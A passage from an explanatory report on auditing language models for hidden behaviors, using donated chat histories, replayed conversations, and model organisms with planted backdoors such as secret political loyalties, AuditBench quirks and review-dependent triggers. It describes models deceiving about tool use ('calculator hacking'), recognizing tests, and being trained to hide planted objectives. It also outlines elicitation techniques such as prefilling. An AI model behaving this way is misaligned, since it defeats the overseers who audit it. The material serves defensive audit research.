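In the simulated-user experiment by Liu and colleagues, clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of unwanted homepage recommendations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Mozilla's result. The simulated users clicked the button 40 times, all on one topic. Mozilla's volunteers went on watching whatever they liked, and Mozilla counted every later recommendation that resembled a rejected video, even if the person had rejected only one. Still, an auditor who relied only on the simulated accounts would have overestimated how well the button works for most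 people.

Auditors can only assign things they control. Mozilla could change what a button did, but not a volunteer's age, health or past.

### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT

Auditors can control a chatbot's memory setting in a real account. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit in which Princeton researchers used this setting. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine) and ran the audit from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections.

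1. Participants answered a survey about their party, ideology, voting plans and demographics. The researchers never gave these answers to ChatGPT, though it may have inferred some of them from earlier conversations.
2. A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account four times, two of them with ChatGPT's memory switched on and two with it off. Some questions were about the Senate candidates or the current administration, and others asked for local election news or voting advice. One asked whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living mattered most.
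3. Participants read every answer and could hide any part of it before sharing. Software then removed other sensitive information.
4. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the partisan slant of every answer on a seven-point scale, where −3 is most favorable to the Democrats and +3 most favorable to the Republicans. A judge rated the four answers to a question side by side, in shuffled order, and did not know which of them had drawn on memory.

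ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so an answer with memory and one without would usually differ even if memory had no effect. Repeating the questions measures this noise. The effect of memory is the average difference between an answer with memory and one without, minus the average difference between two answers with the same memory setting.

Suppose the judges rate the two answers with memory −2 and −2, and the two without memory 0 and −1. The four pairs that combine one answer from each setting have gaps of 2, 1, 2 and 1 points, or 1.5 on average. The pairs within each setting have gaps of 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average. Subtracting 0.5 from 1.5 gives an effect of 1 point. An auditor who asked only once per setting would see a gap of 1 or 2 points and could not tell how much of it was chance. Hannak and colleagues used duplicate accounts to measure chance differences in their study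 of Google, but here the answers with and without memory come from one person's account.

On average, an answer with memory differed from one without memory by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party (p < 0.05).

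The judges counted only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice as openly endorsing a candidate. Both came with memory on, but that would have a 1 in 4 chance of happening even if memory made no difference. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab item also titled *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes two small differences: answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

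The 0.12 figure could also arise because memory makes answers more variable, for example if ChatGPT draws on different past conversations each time. Answers with memory would then differ more from those without, even if they didn't lean consistently in any direction. Subtracting the noise in both settings, as the project's diagram of the method describes, would mostly solve this problem, but the summary describes subtracting only the noise between two memory-off answers, which would not. The shift toward the user's own party is better evidence of a consistent effect, because random variation would not consistently move answers toward that party.

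An average shift of 0.1 points could mean a tiny change for everyone or a large change for a few people. In two examples from the post, the ratings shifted much more. A Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan's Senate race, and the answer's rating went from 0 without memory to −3 with it. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got answers rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Determining how common such large shifts are would require the distribution of effects across users.

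Turning memory off does not make an account anonymous. According to the post, models can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. A behavior triggered by a name would appear in all four answers, so comparing them would not reveal it. To find it, the auditor would have to compare different users or change the name on the account.

The Algorithms+Elections Project calls its results preliminary and warns that the numbers may change as it refines the method and data. It plans a fuller report with more experiments.

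### Donated ChatGPT histories

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 people who used this right to request their ChatGPT histories and donated them. Each received $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey. They donated 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, containing 825,672 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's response. The average participant had been active for 714 days.

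Many of these conversations took place before the study began, so the study could not have affected what users wrote or how ChatGPT responded in them. By contrast, people whose chats went into WildChat, a public dataset, knew in advance that others would see what they wrote.

The donated files also record the time of each message and the model used. If the record names the model that answered, an auditor could count how often ChatGPT moved emotional messages to a different model without notifying the user. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used the same approach to collect 171,264 conversations, including traces of web searches, from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Search traces of this kind exposed Grok's reliance on Musk's posts, although each company's export contains different information.

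Long histories can reveal changes that would take years to observe with a simulated account. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to label messages in which ChatGPT presented itself as human-like, for example by expressing feelings. GPT-4o was 83% accurate when checked against human labels. The share of these messages rose from 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by the end of the data. Users' own tendency to treat ChatGPT as human-like stayed fairly constant, so the researchers attribute the change to the models. Users may still have contributed, since more of them began to treat ChatGPT as a companion, and human-like language was more common in those conversations.

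A donated history does not show how ChatGPT would have answered the same user without the candidate trigger. Suppose ChatGPT recommends loans more often to users who have mentioned debts. It may be responding to the mention of debts, or those users may ask about loans more often. The auditor could look for users who had not mentioned debts but sent nearly the same message, but there may be none in ordinary conversations.

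Donated data may also omit the condition that triggers a behavior. *When Chatbots Accommodate* used donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. The transcripts contained the conversations but not the settings that users or the platforms had chosen. Character.AI's users create their own characters, and if an instruction in a character's description triggered a behavior, the transcript would show the behavior but not the instruction.

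### Who takes part

Volunteers differ from other users, partly because people drop out at every step. About 95% of those whom The Markup approached did not complete registration. Participants needed a desktop or laptop computer, the Chrome browser and an active Facebook account, and many people did not want to install an outside app. Trump voters made up 28% of the panel, although Trump had won 47% of the vote. Hispanic and Latino people made up 6% of the panel but 16% of the population.

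*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports participation figures for a study of donated ChatGPT histories. Of 2,884 participants, 767 completed the study and donated. The researchers contacted those 767 again and received 425 histories, or 15% of the original group. The paper calls the people in its final analysis a "multiply selected cohort".

Entry rules narrow the sample further. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Their participants were 61% male, and only four were 65 or older. Half lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally does not apply. Other researchers have used ChatGPT's export feature instead of legal data requests. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected complete histories this way in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but only from people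 who were registered with a crowdsourcing platform and willing to share their histories for money.

Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, as pollsters do, but weighting cannot account for a group missing from the sample. Selection bias matters less when a study compares each user with themselves. The Princeton estimate applies to the 160 participants regardless of why they volunteered, though the effect may be larger or smaller for other users.

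### What redaction removes

Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of chatbot conversations, including information about health, family and money. Researchers have good reasons to remove such details, but a hidden behavior may depend on them.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users. It replaced details such as names and places with generic labels, so "based in Tibet" and "based in Nepal" would look the same in a dataset like this. Karnam and colleagues chose not to collect the file with each user's name, email address and phone number, so they could not test whether ChatGPT responded differently to certain names.

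One solution is to classify messages before redacting them. The health study already ran a program on each participant's computer to remove personal information before upload. A similar program could check whether a message mentions a candidate trigger and send the researchers only a yes or no. This works only for triggers the auditor already suspects.

What participants choose to hide is unlikely to be random. In the Princeton design, an answer that mentions a user's illness is more likely both to show the influence of memory and to be hidden. The auditor should at least record how much participants hid in each setting, because if they hid more with memory on, the remaining answers could understate its effect. Redaction does have one benefit, since without it a judge could recognize a personalized answer from its details.

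### The chance of including the right user

The arithmetic for queries also applies to users. If a trigger fits 1 user in 1,000, the chance that a random sample of 160 users includes at least one such user is 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰, or about 15%. By the rule of three, a 95% chance would take about 3,000 users. The table gives the chance for samples of the sizes used in these studies, assuming participants were chosen at random.

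| Sample | Users | Fits 1 in 100 | Fits 1 in 1,000 | Fits 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton's audit of ChatGPT | 160 | 80% | 15% | 2% |
| Histories donated under the GDPR | 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| Histories donated in four Global South countries | 1,252 | Over 99% | 71% | 12% |
| Citizen Browser | 2,601 | Over 99% | 93% | 23% |
| Mozilla's button experiment | 22,722 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 90% |

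Selection can greatly reduce these chances. If people who fit the trigger are a quarter as likely to volunteer as everyone else, the 15% chance falls to about 4%. Such a gap could easily occur with triggers such as a psychotic episode or membership in a persecuted group.

An audit can also include an affected user and still miss the behavior. If memory changed one participant's answers by 3 points and nobody else's, the average across 160 people would move by 0.02 points. To see a pattern, an auditor needs several affected users. If one user in 1,000 fits the trigger, the sample would need about 9,200 users for a 95% chance of including at least five who fit it.

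Donated histories work better for finding triggers that depend on the topic or wording. If a topic comes up in 1 of 10,000 conversations, the 138,231 conversations from Karnam and colleagues would contain about 14 examples. A single person who often discusses the topic might have produced some or all of them, so the auditor should count users as well as conversations.

### Triggers that nobody thought to test

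Real users can reveal conditions that no one thought to include in an invented profile. One RegretsReporter volunteer mostly watched wilderness survival videos but kept getting recommendations for extreme right-wing channels. An auditor studying political extremism would have had little reason to simulate that viewer. Mozilla also found that volunteers in countries where English is not a primary language reported regrettable videos at a 60% higher rate. An audit that simulated only English-speaking users would have missed this difference, although volunteers in those countries may also have differed in how readily they reported videos.

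To search donated chatbot histories for hidden triggers, an auditor could randomly divide the donors into two groups, as Sunlight did with its accounts. A judge would flag unusual responses in the first group's conversations, and the auditor would look for what those responses have in common, then check whether the pattern holds in the second group. The split should be by donor rather than by conversation, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If the pattern holds, the auditor can treat it as a candidate trigger and test it with a paired comparison.

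False alarms would be a problem here too, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce more than 800 of them across 825,672 turns. GPT-4o's labels in the study by Karnam and colleagues were right about 77% of the time on average, which may be accurate enough to follow broad trends but not to find a rare behavior.

Users can help auditors narrow the search. RegretsReporter had an optional comment field, and a chatbot audit could ask donors whether and when they had felt that the system treated them differently. Most answers would probably not reveal a hidden behavior, but auditors can test a specific suspicion with few queries.

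## Replaying real conversations through a model under test

An auditor can also use donated conversations to test a different model, by keeping the users' messages, having that model write the next reply, and auditing the reply. Auditors of recommender systems can seldom do this. The counterfactual bots on YouTube replayed real viewing histories, but only through the recommender that YouTube was running at the time. An auditor of language models can send the same conversations to any model that accepts text, and a developer can send them to a model it has not released yet.

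### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with an earlier model. They keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it.
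2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles ChatGPT.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. For each known or newly found kind, a judge labels the replies. The share that shows the behavior is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

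Each replay stops after one reply. A different first reply from the chatbot might have changed the user's later messages, as Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million user conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved misleading the user, for example by inventing the output of a tool.

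### How accurate the forecasts were

The main comparison method, Challenging Prompts, reuses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

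Replay's lead over Challenging Prompts comes partly from one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts. Its prompts never elicited extremism from any of the models, so it could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, replay is correct in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, replay is correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Replay is probably the better method, but 13 cases are too few to say by how much.

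*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that replay's forecasts of the rates had a median error of 1.5-fold, but it found no evidence that replay beats assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Replay did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in 8 of 11, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

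The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate had not changed since GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 11. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the replay environment and ChatGPT. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

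OpenAI says it has since fixed the likely cause, a difference in how the replay ran the model. An outside auditor has a much harder time copying ChatGPT's environment. A behavior that depends on the product's tools can almost disappear from a replay, even one run by the developer.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can discover new behaviors. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated auditor would have found it in replayed conversations before that model's release. This retrospective test covered only one fairly common behavior, so it provides little evidence about whether replay can find rare ones.

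The GPT-5.4 forecasts were not a clean preregistered test either. The researchers revised them after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the comparison methods.

### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or for its saying so. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

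The traditional tests were often recognizable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Replays of agents are harder to make realistic. A coding agent edits files and sends network requests, and an unreleased model that did this on live systems could cause the damage the audit is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate what the tools would have returned. In the first version, a judge that saw a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only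 network access.

OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports less reassuring results from a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The judge mistook simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its replayed runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so Astra's higher rate may simply mean that it mentions tests more often than they do. Still, auditors should measure evaluation awareness for each new model instead of relying on the result for GPT-5.2.

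### An outside auditor's version with WildChat

Outside auditors don't have ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use the chats in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening prompts asked for help with writing and 7% for code.

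WildChat's users are not typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate WildChat, compared with a random sample of Microsoft Copilot users, but describes it as probably the best public dataset of its kind.

To see how well an outsider could do, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's judge uses for the misalignment categories. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error in those categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

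*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for six categories connected with tools and multi-step work. Calculator hacking is one of the six, but GPT-5.1 showed it on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use. Old messages can therefore reveal a new behavior, as long as the auditor gives the model its current tools.

OpenAI's staff ran these replays with the company's own safety systems in place, which an outsider could not do. Sheahan and Carroll had access closer to an outsider's. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies through their APIs, then used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an automated audit that uses invented conversations, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. But both rankings reflect how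 often problems of any kind occur, so a model with one rare hidden behavior and few ordinary faults could rank best in both.

The newer WildChat-4.8M has its own problems. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini account for about 90% of its 3.2 million conversations. Removing duplicates and anything already in the first WildChat left about a million English conversations, and filtering out repeated queries reduced those to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found many automated prompts with identical templates late in the collection period and excluded everything from September 2024 onward. Running repeated queries is mostly wasted effort for an auditor looking for an unknown trigger. The 3.2 million also exclude 1.5 million conversations labeled toxic, some of which might contain the extreme views that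 would trigger a secret loyalty.

### How rare a behavior the audit can detect

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. The threshold is the lowest rate θ for which

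Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10

N is the number of conversations, and the left side is the chance that a behavior with rate θ appears fewer than ten times. Dividing 0.05 by 10 keeps the chance of missing any of the ten kinds below 5%. For N = 700,000, the threshold is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 replies. A behavior at that rate would appear 20 times on average. By the rule of three, a behavior about seven times rarer would still have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but an auditor could easily overlook a single odd reply among 700,000.

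The audit found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, but a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. OpenAI's summary recommends handwritten and adversarial tests for rare, severe failures. An auditor who suspects a trigger can put it in every handwritten prompt instead of relying on how often users wrote it. Replayed conversations have the advantage that they can contain triggers nobody suspected.

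The assumption that an audit will detect any behavior that appears ten times is doubtful for hidden behaviors. For example, if a model steers wealthy users to flights that cost $100 more, each recommendation looks normal on its own. A judge who reads one reply at a time could miss this behavior even if it occurred in every tenth conversation.

Many triggers are also missing from the data, whatever its size:

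| Where the trigger sits | What a WildChat replay contains | What the auditor could add |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or topic | Subjects that users raised up to May 2024 | Newer subjects |
| Who the user is | Facts that users mentioned, without names or contact details | A name, age or home |
| Account history | Only earlier messages in the same conversation | Invented memories |
| Date or deployment setting | The auditor's own settings, but few requests that need newer tools | Other dates, tools and system prompts |
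| Secret passphrase | Nothing, except by luck | Nothing, unless someone reveals it |

### Adding paired changes to a replay

Two studies have already combined real messages with controlled changes. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI replayed the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and changed only the user's stored name. A language model then compared the replies for male-sounding and female-sounding names. To cancel out chance differences, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of harmful ones. For random English prompts, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. When users asked for a story, the rate for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%.

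In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from the behavior and look for its trigger. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat. A language model flags unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments to see what makes the behavior more or less common. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. An investigation costs about $1 to $2. The researchers warn that many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so an auditor should rely on the measured rates.

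These methods suggest a way to look for triggers that combine a suspected condition with an unsuspected one. The following design is an inference from the two studies, and its numbers are illustrative:

1. The auditor draws 2,000 different first messages at random from WildChat.
2. The model answers each message four times. The system prompt says that the user lives in Nepal in two of the runs, Bhutan in the third and Tibet in the fourth.
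3. After removing place names, a judge who doesn't know which reply is which compares one Nepal reply with each of the other three.
4. In half of the messages, the auditor looks for topics where the Tibet replies differ more than the Bhutan replies and the second Nepal replies do. The other half serves to test whatever turns up.
5. For any topic that passes, the auditor edits individual messages, as CHIVE does, to find out what else the behavior depends on.

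Suppose a model writes worse code for users in Tibet, and 1 in 10,000 users lives there. If 7% of messages ask for code, an ordinary replay of 100,000 conversations would contain, on average, less than one request that meets both conditions. The design above would contain about 140, and the auditor would not need to think of testing code requests in advance.

With about 70 coding requests in each half, the test would detect only large effects. Detecting the difference CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1 would take several hundred requests per group. But once the coding results looked suspicious, the auditor could draw thousands more coding requests from the same dataset.

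The added facts can also clash with the message, for example when a user who supposedly lives in Tibet asks about parking near their home in Ohio. The model might then treat the conversation as a test, so the auditor should remove such cases from all four groups. Using only first messages avoids another inconsistency, since earlier replies in a conversation would come from a model that had not seen the added fact. But it also prevents the auditor from finding a behavior that starts only after a long conversation.

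## How outside tests fare on models with planted behaviors

Auditing a deployed model does not show how good the audit is, because nobody knows how many hidden behaviors it missed. To measure this, researchers train a planted behavior into a model, give the model to an auditor, and record how often the auditor finds the behavior. They can run the same audit on an unmodified copy to see how often the auditor reports a behavior that isn't there. They can also control how much the auditor knows at the start.

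### The secret-loyalty study

Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician, whom they call A, in three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user with extreme views wanted to take drastic action that would help A, the models encouraged it, even if it was violent. Otherwise they acted like ordinary assistants.

The behavior appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the three models' test conversations that met both conditions (200 per model). When the user did not hold extreme views, it appeared in at most 5 of 200 conversations. When a user with extreme views supported a different politician, it appeared in at most 1 of 100. On ordinary WildChat conversations, the models' word probabilities barely differed from the original models'. An auditor who replayed WildChat through these models, or collected donated chats from typical users, would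 probably have noticed nothing.

The main audit used five techniques with fixed prompts:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model continues
- prefilling what looks like the model's private notes
- dropping the chat format and having the model continue a piece of raw text
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

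The researchers sent each technique's ten prompts three times each, which produced 150 responses for each model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The last three columns of the table show the number of confirmed detections among those 150.

| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
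| 3 | The same, plus the trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the politician's name | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | The trigger, the politician and the behavior | 7 | 20 | 25 |

The best result at level 4 was 17% (5 of 30), from asking the 7B model directly. At level 5 it was 33%, from asking the 32B model. The unmodified models produced no confirmed detections at any level. A person read each response that the judge had flagged and rejected about a third of the flags.

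The choice of prompts and the strict scoring help explain the zeros at level 3, even though the auditor knew the trigger and the models responded to it 70% of the time. The fixed prompts mostly tried to elicit statements about the model's loyalty and did not imitate a user who would trigger it. The judge's instructions were to count a confession only if it named A, the right trigger and the right behavior, because models under this kind of pressure often produce false confessions.

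Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, the automated auditor, which can play such a user. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level. At levels 1 to 3 it never set off the behavior. At level 5 it did so in 8 of the 20 conversations with the 1.5B model, 10 with the 7B model and 8 with the 32B model. However, the unmodified 1.5B model also looked loyal to A in 14 of its 20 conversations. An auditor without an unmodified copy for comparison could have flagged a model that had no planted behavior.

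Petri's results also depend on how it is set up. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, and varied the background material that the auditing model could consult. Adding an unrelated codebase lowered one average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. Adding records of the target's behavior on a related benchmark raised another from 1.7 to 6.1. A low score from Petri may therefore reflect the setup as much as the model.

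Nobody seems to have simulated extreme supporters of many different politicians, which is probably what a platform auditor with level 3 knowledge would do. If the behavior appeared in 40% of conversations about the right politician, as it did for two of the models at level 5, six such conversations would miss it only about 5% of the time. Covering 50 politicians would take 300 conversations. Petri had only 20 at level 3 and was not told which politicians to try.

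An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to test every combination of politician and condition. Lamerton and Roger consider this impractical for even a moderately long list. At their example rate of 20 conversations per combination, 50 politicians and 20 conditions would take 20,000 conversations, and a judge would have to read each one.

### How much a zero rules out

If a technique detects nothing in 30 responses, its true detection rate could still be near 10%, by the rule of three. A technique with that rate would be useful, since 100 tries would produce about ten detections.

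Combining the five techniques gives 0 successes out of 150 for each model and level, which lowers the limit to about 2%, but this limit applies only to the average success rate. The average would also be 2% if one technique worked 10% of the time and the other four never worked. The combined result therefore makes it unlikely that all five techniques work a little, but one of them could still work fairly well.

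Combining one technique's results across the three models and the three lower levels is more informative. The total is 0 of 270, which gives an upper limit of about 1% if the technique works about equally well in all nine cases.

These limits also assume that the responses are independent, but each prompt was sent three times. If the three responses to a prompt always agreed, 30 responses would count as only ten independent ones, and the limit for a single technique would rise to 26%. The 270 responses come from at most 30 different prompts, so in the worst case their limit would rise to about 10%.

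Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used larger samples and a different trigger. They planted five behaviors, such as leaving out safety warnings, that appeared only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the responses. They then tried ten attacks on these five models and on five control models without the hidden behaviors. Half of the attacks used prefilling, and half had the model play a character other than the assistant. With 100 responses per attack and model, the planted behaviors appeared at indistinguishable rates in both groups. (Their own detection method does separate the groups, but it requires training the model further.)

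A paired comparison might have done better here. Sending the same requests with "a person will check this response" and then with "this response goes straight to the user" would have tested the trigger itself. Whether a response will be reviewed is also a fairly obvious candidate trigger.

### Swapping the politician

Lamerton and Roger ran one test that works like a paired-profile comparison. They repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians' names in place of A's. With A's name, 18% of 50 responses showed the loyalty, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. The other politicians served as placebos, so their rates show how often the prompts produced a false positive.

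This check provides moderate evidence. A two-proportion test comparing A with the closest alternative gives a p-value of about 0.14. Comparing A with all four alternatives together gives roughly 0.01, if they averaged 6%.

The check also worked only at level 5, where the auditor had been told the politician, the trigger and the behavior. When Petri was given the politician but not the trigger, swapping the names made no meaningful difference, so the check can confirm an existing suspicion about A but could not have raised it.

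The contrast is much clearer in the original test conversations, where the behavior activates near 70% of the time for A and at most 1% of the time for other politicians. The swapped-name audit's weakness was therefore its prompts, which rarely set off the behavior even for A. Ten conversations per politician would be enough to make A stand out if they fit the trigger well.

Testing a subject close to the trigger can sometimes help too. In a less selective version of the 7B model, the behavior also appeared in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, most often those who resembled A. Some of these were probably judge errors, and Lamerton and Roger estimate the true figure was closer to 13. Still, an auditor who had tested only a politician similar to A might have noticed signs of the behavior and tried other similar politicians.

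### AuditBench

The secret-loyalty study tested one behavior. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used four training methods for each behavior, producing 56 models. Some models learned from sample conversations that showed the behavior, and others from documents that described it. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

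The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and change its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. The agent audited every model 16 times in each configuration. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behavior.

| Tool added to plain chat | Successful runs |
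|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

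The three best tools were all black-box. Much of the benefit came from the second model, which supplied up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When free to choose, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

Extra information could also mislead the agent. It identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with plain chat, but in only 37 with Petri's results, partly because it spent its time on leads from Petri. One planted behavior made the model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

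Even the best success rate, 58%, overestimates what an auditor could achieve. The agent knew that each model had a planted behavior, and a report counted as successful even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. On a deployed model, someone would have to check all ten. The tools also required more control than a consumer chat product offers, such as the ability to send text without chat formatting.

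The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and on these models no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a deployed model cannot know which group the model resembles.

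The average also mixes conditional behaviors with behaviors that appear almost everywhere, such as flattery, and that plain chat usually finds. In a March 2026 summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues name three conditional behaviors that plain chat often failed to trigger at all. One is a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another appears only when the model treats its task as writing training data. The third, Contextual Optimism, is closest to a platform auditor's problem because its trigger is a fact about the user. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else.

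The agent rarely found Contextual Optimism through plain chat. When it had the target model write the user's messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a candidate trigger. The agent then confirmed the trigger with something close to a paired-profile comparison. It compared how the target treated users from different AI companies and saw the favoritism. On the two models with the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs and 14 of 16 runs.

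This probably worked because the model's training data mentioned Anthropic researchers. It would be less likely to work on a behavior that comes from a hidden system prompt or from a product's choice of model.

Planting a behavior can also go wrong. In an early version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data caused some models to add invented user messages to their own answers, and the team had to retrain them and repeat the experiments. An auditor could have noticed that those models were unusual without finding the planted behavior. Other planted behaviors hardly show. Kane and colleagues tested their detection method on seven of the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3 14B, after filtering them by how clearly each showed its behavior compared with the original model. When an audit finds nothing in a model whose behavior barely shows, the cause may be the weak behavior rather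 than the audit method.

### A blind auditing game

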